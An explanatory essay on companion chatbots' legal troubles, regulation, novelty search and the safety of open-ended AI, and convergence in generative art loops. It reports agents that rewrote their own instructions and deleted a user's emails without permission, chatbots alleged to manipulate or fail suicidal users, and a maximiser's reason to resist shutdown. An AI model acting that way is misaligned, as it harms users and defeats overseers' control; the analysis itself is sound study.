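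Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December, and said it would shut the platform down if no bidder would keep it running.

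The lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's Chapter 11 filing, but the company's running costs were probably a bigger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's declaration, as reported by 404 Media. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even without the lawsuits. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and by August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

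In the same filings, the company described its user base as "large and engaged". Engagement can be a poor proxy for friendship. It can also be a poor proxy for profit, because each extra message adds to a chatbot company's computing costs and most of these users paid little or nothing. Character.AI had introduced advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in 2026 to earn more from them.

The bankruptcy also puts many companions at risk at once. When Replika changed its characters in 2023, the company could restore the old versions for users who missed them. If Character.AI closes, there may be nobody to restore its characters. A sale could also give the buyer records of very private conversations. Bot Mutiny reports that on October 14 a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, and reserved the right to object.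 Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent but non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

### The suits against OpenAI

Character.AI sells companionship and entertainment. ChatGPT is a general assistant that people mostly use for tasks, but families and states accuse it of causing similar harms.

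The best-known case is Raine v. OpenAI, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. According to the complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the fall of 2024 and later confided in it. The Raines allege that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death, even though OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

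OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Unlike Character.AI's appeal to free speech, this defense concerns what caused the death and who was responsible. If both sides' figures are right, ChatGPT responded to him as it should have only some of the time, yet it would have passed a test that checks whether a chatbot ever offers a crisis line.

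On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. The suits should therefore count as one set of allegations in eight courts rather than eight independent findings. No court has ruled on them. Lawyers also filed four suits for private individuals in San Francisco that day, and a proposed class action over children's data had reached a federal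 court a day earlier.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety, especially to parents, and not delivering it. They say ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage violence and suicide, fed delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Like the critics of companion apps, they point to flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that the company wanted to make users dependent. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users.

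Some of the alleged harms come from failed tasks, such as tax advice that an accountant could show was wrong. The suicides and delusions mostly involve long personal conversations in which the user hadn't set a task that anyone could check. In Raine, the family says that use of the same product shifted from tasks to personal conversations within months.

So it doesn't seem to matter much whether a company sells a chatbot as a companion or an assistant. The lack of a task could still matter within a conversation, because the model has a right answer to aim for when a student asks about geometry but not when the student confides in it. The lawsuits can't settle this, because lawyers choose cases in which somebody came to serious harm, which leaves out the confiding conversations that went well. But they do show that developers of general assistants have to deal with the problem too, since people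 will sometimes use any assistant they can talk to freely as a companion.

The states' legal theory also avoids the problem of the missing success criterion, but in a different way from Conway's. Under consumer-protection law, a court compares a product with what the company said about it. If OpenAI tells parents that its app is suitable for a 13-year-old, a court can ask whether that was true without deciding how a chatbot ought to treat a sad teenager. The weakness is that a company can meet this standard by promising less.

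### What the number of cases can't show

Stan counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI in June 2026, while Character.AI had settled five in the group that KEYT described. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and Character.AI has reported about 20 million a month. That is about one suit for every 40 million ChatGPT users and one for every 4 million Character.AI users, so OpenAI's higher total doesn't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous.

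The second comparison isn't reliable either, because the number of suits depends on more than the number of people harmed. Character.AI's users are younger, and many spend far longer on the app than someone asking ChatGPT for a recipe. Publicity also brings in more plaintiffs, and lawyers prefer cases with complete chat records and a defendant that can pay.

Even a full count of the deaths among a chatbot's users wouldn't show how many the chatbot had caused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an app has 10 million users and that 10 in every 100,000 similar people who don't use it die by suicide each year. If the app had no effect, 1,000 of its users would die by suicide each year. If it raised the risk by a tenth, 1,100 would die, and if it lowered the risk by a tenth, 900 would. In all three cases, some families would find distressing conversations on a phone, and a few would sue. To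 tell the cases apart, researchers would also need to know how many people use the app and the suicide rate among similar people who don't.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate measures how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but not whether its replies help or harm them.

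A single case can still provide details that a count can't: chat records show what the bot said, and internal documents can show whether the company had noticed. If a chatbot urged someone to hide their distress from their parents, that fault is worth fixing whether or not it changed the outcome.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly listed what a companion must not do or what warnings it must give. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect on November 5, 2025, sets such requirements without saying what a companion should achieve. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask about the user's feelings without prompting and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of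 a conversation (required at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

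The three-hour reminders will reach few people. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day with the chatbot. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night might never see a reminder. The reminders could help with extreme sessions like XiaoIce's 29-hour chat, but most of the attachment researchers have measured grew in much shorter conversations.

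From July 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The count will be useful, but it won't be a reliable measure of success. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the software has become better at detecting distress, or because it now sends a hotline number to anyone who mentions a bad day.

Early drafts of the bill came closer to regulating the training objective, because they would have required reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. Another California bill, AB 1064, would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably do certain things, including putting engagement ahead of safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he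 thought it could amount to a ban on minors using such products.

In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority used an older law to fine Luka, Replika's maker, €5 million. The authority found that Luka had processed users' data without a legal basis, given them an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective system for checking ages. The same rules apply to other online services, such as shopping sites. They cover data handling, so an app could meet all of them and still be a bad companion.

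Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule, too, sets no standard for the conversation that follows the disclosure. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that talked a user out of seeing a doctor might fall under the ban. One that briefly delayed people with a teasing farewell probably wouldn't, because no single delay does significant harm.

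Washington State's House Bill 2225, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require operators to take reasonable measures to keep companions from feigning loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to leave. The rule is specific enough to test with an audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues. It clearly covers "Please don't leave, I need you!", but it's less clear whether it covers a hint about one more thing to say, which kept people in the chat longest.

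## Algorithms that search for novelty instead of a goal

Companion apps have no task, but companies still train them toward goals such as longer conversations. Some researchers have removed the goal on purpose. In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, an algorithm that scores each attempt only by how much it differs from earlier ones. Researchers have since used related methods to produce images and game worlds, and some see them as a route to far more capable AI. If lacking a goal is dangerous in itself, we should see that danger in these systems.

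### How novelty search works

An evolutionary algorithm makes many attempts, scores them, and makes small random changes to the highest scorers to produce the next batch. The score normally measures how close an attempt came to the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) kept this procedure but replaced the score. Their attempts were small neural networks that each steered a simulated robot through a maze.

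The designer first chooses a behavior description, a few numbers that summarize what an attempt did. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where the robot ended up, so two robots that reached the same corner by different routes count as the same. The algorithm also keeps an archive of behaviors that were unusual when they first appeared. It then gives each new attempt x a novelty score, which is its average distance from the k most similar behaviors in the archive and the current batch:

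ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those nearest neighbors. The highest scorers reproduce, and any attempt that scores above a set threshold joins the archive.

Take a robot in a straight corridor, and describe its behavior by how many meters from the door it ends up. The archive contains 1, 2 and 4, and k is 2. To keep things simple, ignore the rest of the current batch. A robot that ends up at 9 is 5 meters from its nearest neighbor and 7 from the next, and one that ends up at 3 is 1 meter from each of its neighbors:

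ρ(9) = (5 + 7) / 2 = 6

ρ(3) = (1 + 1) / 2 = 1

The algorithm therefore favors the robot at 9. If that robot joins the archive, the next one to end up at 9 scores only (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5. This lower score for repeats keeps the search moving to new positions.

If there were an open stairwell at 9 meters and the robot fell down it, its score would still be 6, because the formula contains only distances. Accidents don't raise the score either, and a robot that fell down a stairwell at 3 meters would score 1. But a search that keeps rewarding new behavior will probably reach some harmful behavior eventually, and may then breed from it. Goal-directed search can have the same problem. A robot scored on how far it gets from the door would also do well by falling down the stairwell at 9 meters.

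Adding the fall to the behavior description would make the problem worse, because falling would then count as another way to be different. People choose the description, and it determines which differences count. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that what the search explores and how much diversity it achieves therefore depend on the designer's beliefs.

### Why ignoring the goal can help reach it

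Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with an otherwise identical algorithm that scored robots by how close they finished to the exit. They also tried selecting robots at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that could reach the exit:

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
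| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average to solve the medium maze, while a search aiming for the exit needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, aiming for the exit worked no better than choosing at random.

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the exit, and the real route first leads away from it. A robot in a dead end scores well for being close to the exit, so the goal-directed algorithm keeps breeding from it and discards robots that have started along the right route. Lehman and Stanley call such a goal deceptive. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together first to get free. Novelty search rewards robots for reaching a dead end only the first few times, and after that they have to end up somewhere new to be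 rewarded.

Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. A goal-directed score favors robots that fall as far forward as possible, which doesn't help them learn to walk. Novelty search rewards falling in new ways. Once it has tried the easy ways to fall, the robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

Novelty search still needs some help from people who know what they want. Lehman and Stanley described robots by where they finished because the goal was to finish in the right place. When they described robots only by their distance from the exit, which treats very different places as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The walls helped too, because without two of them, a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, and it learned little about mazes.

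Someone also has to check whether any robot has reached the exit, or the search would go on forever. These experiments therefore used a success criterion to decide when to stop but not to train the robots, whereas a companion chatbot is trained on a success criterion but has none for when to stop.

### New, but possible to learn from

The robots that wandered outside the maze were doing something new, but hardly anything interesting. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to capture the difference. They call a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer looks at the system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. The two conditions are:

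Novel: for every t and every later T, there is a T′ after T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E stands for the expected value. For somebody who has seen ten pictures by an art program, the first condition requires that some picture after picture 20 be harder to predict than picture 20. The second requires that they would predict picture 20 better after seeing 15 pictures than after seeing ten.

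A television showing random static fails the first condition, because once you know it is static, no later screen is harder to predict than the last. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated random channels, it fails the second, because seeing the old channels doesn't help you predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is watching. A program that designs aircraft might be open-ended to an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from the designs and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. An art program that uses its own output as input isn't necessarily open-ended, since some that do this with images converge on a few familiar scenes.

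One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples of open-endedness is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from. But AlphaGo was trained with a clear goal, to win. So open-endedness and the lack of a goal are separate properties, and an argument about the dangers of one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

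A distance formula can't distinguish interesting novelty from trivial novelty. A household robot guided by one could spend forever arranging the silverware in slightly new ways. *OMNI* (Zhang et al., 2023), which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote with two other researchers, argues that attempts to define interestingness with a formula keep producing trivial variations like these. It proposes asking a language model instead, since the model has learned from so much writing about what people find interesting or boring.

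They tested this on an agent learning tasks in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The system first measures learning progress, meaning how much the agent's success rate on each task has changed recently, and favors tasks where it is changing fast. This removes many tasks that are too easy or impossible. GPT-3 then gets a description of the game and a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and predicts which other tasks a person would find interesting to learn next. The system multiplies the weight of every task GPT-3 predicts a person would find boring by 0.001.

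The agent faced 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the interesting and boring tasks all had equal learning progress, only 14% of the agent's practice would go to the interesting ones. With a judge that sorted them perfectly and reduced the weight of each boring task to 0.001, that share would be over 99%. The agents with a judge outperformed those that relied on learning progress alone. But because the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, the experiment mainly shows that GPT-3 could recognize a fairly obvious distinction.

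*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a later system that also invents the tasks and writes the code for them. After creating a task, the system retrieves the most similar ones from its archive and uses a language model to judge whether the new one is interesting by comparison. This is similar to the original novelty score, but the model's judgment replaces the average distance.

The judge's ratings then matter a great deal. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of how interesting various math problems were. The models captured some aspects of human judgment, but generally not how much people differ. Only Mistral 7B Instruct came close to the human spread of ratings. A system with such a judge could keep producing work for one kind of taste and discard things that many people would have liked. The judge is also a proxy, much like the reward models that companies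 use for companion chatbots, so a system could learn to produce things that the judge overrates.

### Control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, an early paper on the dangers, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that open-ended systems are hard to control because their designers influence the results only indirectly. They distinguish three things that can differ. The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, there are also agent incentives, which are what the agents themselves come to pursue.

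In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward the result they want directly, such as accuracy in a classifier. In open-ended search, the incentive is more of a guess about what kind of pressure will lead to good results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products. Their main example is evolution, which selected only for survival and reproduction but also produced human intelligence. Humans then developed desires of their own and invented birth control, which prevents the reproduction that evolution selected for.

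Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it may also discover and publish better ways to make biological weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what everyone works on, and progress suffers. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know how to get the benefits of the first without its risks, and they say they have few confident recommendations.

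Sheth, Wehner and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), which develops a case they first made in 2025. They argue that the safety problems of open-ended systems differ in kind from those of systems with a bounded task. But the systems they have in mind both lack a fixed goal and keep changing themselves. Only the lack of a fixed goal is relevant to whether a missing success criterion is dangerous, so it helps to separate the two properties when considering each of the main risks.

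#### Unpredictability

Sheth and colleagues derive this risk from the definition of open-endedness. By that definition, there is always a later product that an observer would predict less well, and so consider less likely. Nobody can check all the future products in advance, and one of them might be dangerous.

The derivation is correct, but it applies only to an observer who stopped watching at time t. By the same definition, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting. Surprising behavior also isn't necessarily harmful, because the harm it can do depends on what the system has access to. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts, but AlphaGo could only place stones on a board.

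Sheth and colleagues also point out that a fixed reward makes a system easier to predict, because it will probably do things that earn a high reward. This part of the risk does come from lacking a goal. People can't predict AlphaGo's moves, but they can predict that it will win, whereas with novelty search they can't predict the result either. But most of the unpredictability comes from rewarding novelty, since a system without a goal can be completely predictable, as a screensaver is.

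#### Drift away from the original alignment

A system that was safe when its developers tested it may not stay safe. Sheth and colleagues express this with an alignment loss, which measures how far a product departs from human values. A product passes if its expected loss is at most a threshold ε. Today's products can pass while later ones exceed ε, though they acknowledge that this doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

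Their example is OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act as a personal agent on someone's computer. One such agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing its own character. Its behavior drifted, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

The risk of drift comes from a system's ability to change itself. An agent that books flights could also drift by rewriting its instructions, while a program with no goal would stay the same if it had no way to alter itself. A success criterion would mainly help people notice drift by giving them a test to repeat every week, but they can repeat safety tests without one, such as checking whether the agent still asks before it deletes anything.

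#### Loss of control

Sheth and colleagues give two reasons why open-ended systems are hard to control. The first is the lack of an explicit goal, which leaves designers with no direct way to steer toward valuable or safe results. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the same difficulty. The second is that these systems change themselves, so guidance that worked at first may stop working as a system gains skills and its surroundings change.

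Indirect control sometimes works well. Ecoffet and colleagues mention that people bred tame foxes in only 30 generations, even though they couldn't design a fox. But the cane toads people released in Australia to solve one problem failed to solve it and did serious ecological damage. One difference is that the fox breeders could choose again in every generation, while nobody could take back the toads after releasing them.

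Control also means being able to stop a system. Sheth and colleagues describe another OpenClaw agent that began deleting its user's emails. The user had told it to ask first, but the software shortened the agent's memory when it filled up, and the instruction was lost. The user couldn't stop the agent remotely. This agent had a task and kept working on it, so the incident is evidence about long-running agents with unreliable memories and no good way to stop them, but only weak evidence about systems without goals.

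### Is novelty just another goal?

Novelty search arguably does have an objective, which is a high novelty score. Lehman and Stanley write that their algorithm solves the hard maze "when finding novel behavior is the objective". *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) likewise describes novelty search as having no explicit task objective "other than to maximise novelty". On this view, novelty search is ordinary optimization of a stand-in measure and should fail in the same ways as other optimization of that kind.

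The maze with missing walls supports this, since robots there could keep scoring as novel without learning to navigate. Zhang and colleagues explain such failures with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The principle also applies to engagement.

A chatbot can reuse a reply that keeps people talking, but a behavior becomes less novel as it is repeated. Novelty search therefore can't settle on one extreme result, such as the imaginary AI system that turns the whole world into paperclips. It still has consistent tendencies. According to *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020), it favors individuals that are very mobile in the space of behaviors, which makes later generations better at producing variety. The scoring selects for this trait even though nobody asked for it.

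Ecoffet and colleagues offer some support for the view that systems without goals are safer. They argue that much of what makes human life good, such as love, justice and creativity, exists because people don't pursue only what evolution rewarded. A system that isn't tied to one objective might likewise develop better aims than its designers could have specified. This is possible, but evolution is a single example, and the humans judging how well it turned out are themselves its products. The same freedom could also produce agents that care about nothing we value.

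Novelty search has no reason to resist being switched off, because it only scores attempts and copies the best ones, without planning ahead. This safety comes from the lack of planning rather than the lack of a goal. A capable agent that planned ahead to maximize novelty would have a reason to stay switched on, since it could produce more by running longer.

### Setting a minimum before novelty counts

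Designers can rule some things out while keeping most of the freedom of novelty search by setting a minimal criterion, a condition that an attempt must meet before it can reproduce. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, describe the criterion on Earth as surviving long enough to make a copy of oneself. To reproduce in Chromaria, a simulated world, a creature only has to plant itself somewhere with colors similar to its own.

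In the corridor example, the criterion could be that the robot must not fall:

score(x) = ρ(x) if the robot stayed upright, and 0 if it fell

The robot at 9 now scores 0 instead of 6, so the algorithm breeds from the robot at 3. The designer only had to specify what the robot must not do, not where it should go.

Setting a minimum can even help the search. In two maze experiments, novelty search with a minimal criterion found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or goal-directed search did. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) used this approach to evolve mazes together with the robots that solve them, and a single run produced a wide range of both. These results count against Sheth and colleagues' claim that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily makes the third worse. The criteria weren't about safety, but the experiments show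 that a restriction doesn't always slow a search down, since it may remove mostly useless attempts.

Sheth and colleagues suggest adding safety constraints to this kind of method and having language models judge the risk where nobody can write a precise rule. They also propose keeping the search close to behaviors already known to be safe, although staying closer reduces what it can discover.

Two problems are harder. First, designers can only forbid harms they have thought of, but open-ended systems are meant to produce things nobody thought of. Second, the algorithm has to run an attempt to find out whether the robot falls. This is harmless in a simulation, but a real robot would already have fallen down the stairs. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a test in which an algorithm must discover as many new behaviors as possible without ever crashing into a wall. To pass, it would have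 to predict which attempts are dangerous, which is difficult when the attempts are new.

### How much of this applies to companion apps

Developers of companion apps select replies that score well with a reward model instead of running searches like these, so a chatbot's replies become more like the ones that have already succeeded. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended, because an observer who had learned the patterns in the data would eventually stop being surprised. Human users could take years to stop being surprised, since nobody can remember that much text. Hughes and colleagues add that a model could become open-ended if it combined ideas in its context and had some outside check on which ones were valid, but a companion has no such check.

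Most companions don't continually change themselves either. Meta updated its AI characters in separate versions that people could test before release, which makes drift much easier to catch than in an agent that edits itself every night.

Sheth and colleagues describe a continuum from fixed models to fully open-ended agents, with language models that have lasting memory somewhere in between. The same model can behave differently after a month of conversations. GPT-4.1, for example, asked distressed people fewer follow-up questions each week. This drift is mild, but it would become more serious if a company let companions rewrite their own personas.

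The point about indirect control applies more directly. Ecoffet and colleagues give the designer of a social media app as one example of someone who sets incentives without choosing the results. Chai's researchers were in the same position when they rewarded replies that users answered.

A minimal criterion would also be easy to add to a companion that chooses among several candidate replies. For example, the software could discard any reply that begs the user to stay, then pick the most engaging of the rest. Unlike the robot on the stairs, a bad reply does no harm if the software rejects it before the user sees it. The method works less well for harms that build up over months, such as dependence on the chatbot, because each reply could pass the check on its own.

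## Art systems that run without a human judge

Novelty search rewards a system for being different. Most art-making systems have no such reward, and it is unusually hard to say what else to reward them for. Many different pictures could be good answers to "a lighthouse in a storm", and there is no test for which is best.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of language models' answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or liked the answers about equally. Training a system on such scores could therefore narrow it to one taste, which is also a risk when language models judge what is interesting.

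Some art systems leave the judge out altogether. Others bring one in from outside, such as a crowd of voters.

### An image generator and an image describer in a loop

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop and let them run. Stable Diffusion XL draws a picture from a text. LLaVA, a model that takes images as input, describes the picture in at most 50 words, and the description becomes the text for the next picture. Neither model learns during the run.

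The researchers used a form of novelty search to select 100 scene descriptions that were as varied as possible. They ran each one for 100 rounds at each of seven temperature settings, which control how random the describer's wording is, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal. The pictures turned into people reading in a library, the library became more luxurious, and the run ended with an empty, ornate red room.

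Other runs ended in stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". At every temperature, the change per round leveled off after about 20 rounds. Higher temperatures produced more change from one picture to the next, but the runs ended in much the same scenes. When the researchers grouped the final descriptions from all 700 runs by similarity, 12 groups fitted best.

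The number 12 is a rough count. The same method found 14 to 20 groups when the researchers applied it to each temperature separately, and the full set can't contain fewer motifs than one of its parts. Some of the groups are also broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery". But the repetition is easy to see in the pictures. The same bridge, lone tree and room with three tall windows keep turning up among 100 runs with different starting points.

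The result held when Hintze and colleagues combined four image generators with four describers and ran each pair 40 times. The runs again produced clusters of similar pictures, though the motifs varied slightly from pair to pair. The choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per round, while the choice of generator explained 0.2%. A similar loop in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also settled within a few rounds.

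Hintze and colleagues let some runs continue for 1,000 rounds, and the picture from round 100 seemed to recur. They didn't analyze these long runs systematically, and they mention that a run occasionally jumps from one motif to another.

A different kind of loop converged much less. Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, started from 100 images and had a model repeatedly shift each picture to one side and fill in the empty strip. Horváth tracked d, the distance between two runs in the model's internal features, and fitted a simple rule:

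next d ≈ λd + ε

Here λ is the share of the distance that remains after a round, and ε is the difference that each round adds. The distance levels off at r = ε/(1 − λ). In one setup with Stable Diffusion 2, λ was 0.30 and ε was 0.92, which gives an r of about 1.31. Two sets of features with nothing in common would be about 1.41 apart, so the runs drew closer at first but stayed far from identical. This is compatible with Hintze and colleagues' results, because internal features differ from what a viewer sees. But Horváth's loop had no captions, and reducing every picture to 50 words may cause much of the narrowing.

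### Why the loop drifts toward the familiar

The computer scientist Elgammal (2026) points out in *'Visual elevator music'* that any translation between pictures and words loses details, whether a person or a machine does it. After many translations, only the most stable elements remain. Hintze and colleagues compare their loop to experiments in which people retold a story from memory, each working from the previous person's version. The stories drifted toward what the tellers already expected.

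Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried politician has a 10% chance of disappearing from the picture in any round, because the caption has room for only 50 words. After he disappears, he has a 1% chance of returning in each round, because few pictures of grand rooms include a worried politician. In the long run he appears in 0.01/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 9%, of the pictures, whether or not he was in the first. Ornate furniture, with a 1% chance of disappearing and a 10% chance of returning, appears in about 91%. This can happen without either model preferring furniture, because each fills gaps with whatever usually goes with the rest of the scene, and many rounds of this are enough to produce the difference.

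The models learned from their training data what usually goes together. Hintze and colleagues suspect that this data contains too many stock photos and tourist pictures. That's plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the data. Their instruction to describe each image in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have made stormy skies more likely.

Hintze and colleagues write of AI systems that "judge their own creative outputs", but their loop generates pictures without evaluating them. The describer only describes each picture, and nothing compares it with the original prompt or rejects it if it is dull. As remedies, the researchers suggest explicit rewards for novelty or having people keep selecting the pictures. Elgammal also wants systems to have incentives to deviate, since "producing endless variations is not the same as producing innovation".

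A clear target doesn't guarantee that an art system that works in a loop will improve. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), one model describes a picture, another tries to redraw it over several turns, and language models score how close it gets. Gemini 3.1's drawings improved over the turns, but GPT-Image-1.5's stayed the same or got worse.

Hintze and colleagues' loop fails without optimizing any measure as it runs, so it doesn't fit neatly with the view that these systems fail only because they optimize a bad measure. The failure is also harmless, as people who think systems without goals are safer would expect. Conversations between language models with no task can drift in a similar way.

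### Do language models all give the same answers?

A loop magnifies small tendencies, so answers in ordinary use could be much less alike. Jiang and colleagues tested single answers by having more than 70 models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar these were on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

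Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures mean little without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers to compare, and people have called time a river since antiquity. Some convergence remains despite these criticisms, because pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas.

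Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording a request helps. For example, telling a model that it is a poet known for startling imagery cut the most common idea's share of the answers a labeling model could classify from 48% to about 35%, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing human comparison, using 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for two different models and 0.657 for two people. The fairest test compares two different models with two people, and the gap there is 0.093. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Cutting them to the same length hardly changed the result, but that check covered only answers from a single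 model.

The sameness is real, but smaller than it appeared in the first study. The single-model figure may still matter most in practice because, as Davey and colleagues argue, people hear from many humans but tend to consult the same chatbot.

### Botto, which learns from votes

The German artist Mario Klingemann launched Botto in 2021 as an artist that a crowd would guide. According to Botto's documentation, an algorithm combines random words and phrases into prompts, and image generators turn them into as many as 70,000 pictures a week. A "taste model" picks 350 of these for a vote among people who hold Botto's cryptocurrency, and the weekly winner goes to auction. The votes train both the taste model and the choice of prompts, so a popular picture of flowers leads to more flowers. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Botto's sales have passed $6 million.

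Botto therefore optimizes predicted votes. Its taste model selects pictures in the same way that reward models select a companion's replies, but it is much more selective. It passes about one picture in 200, while Chai's reward model usually picked one reply in four.

Votes are a stand-in for artistic quality, but voters can also have a financial motive. The training doesn't use sale prices, but Botto originally spent its auction proceeds on buying back its own currency to make the voters' holdings more valuable, which gave them a reason to choose pictures that would sell for high prices (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022, *Botto*). The community has since changed how it distributes rewards, but Klingemann acknowledged to Fortune (2025) that voters may still be torn between their own taste and what they think will sell.

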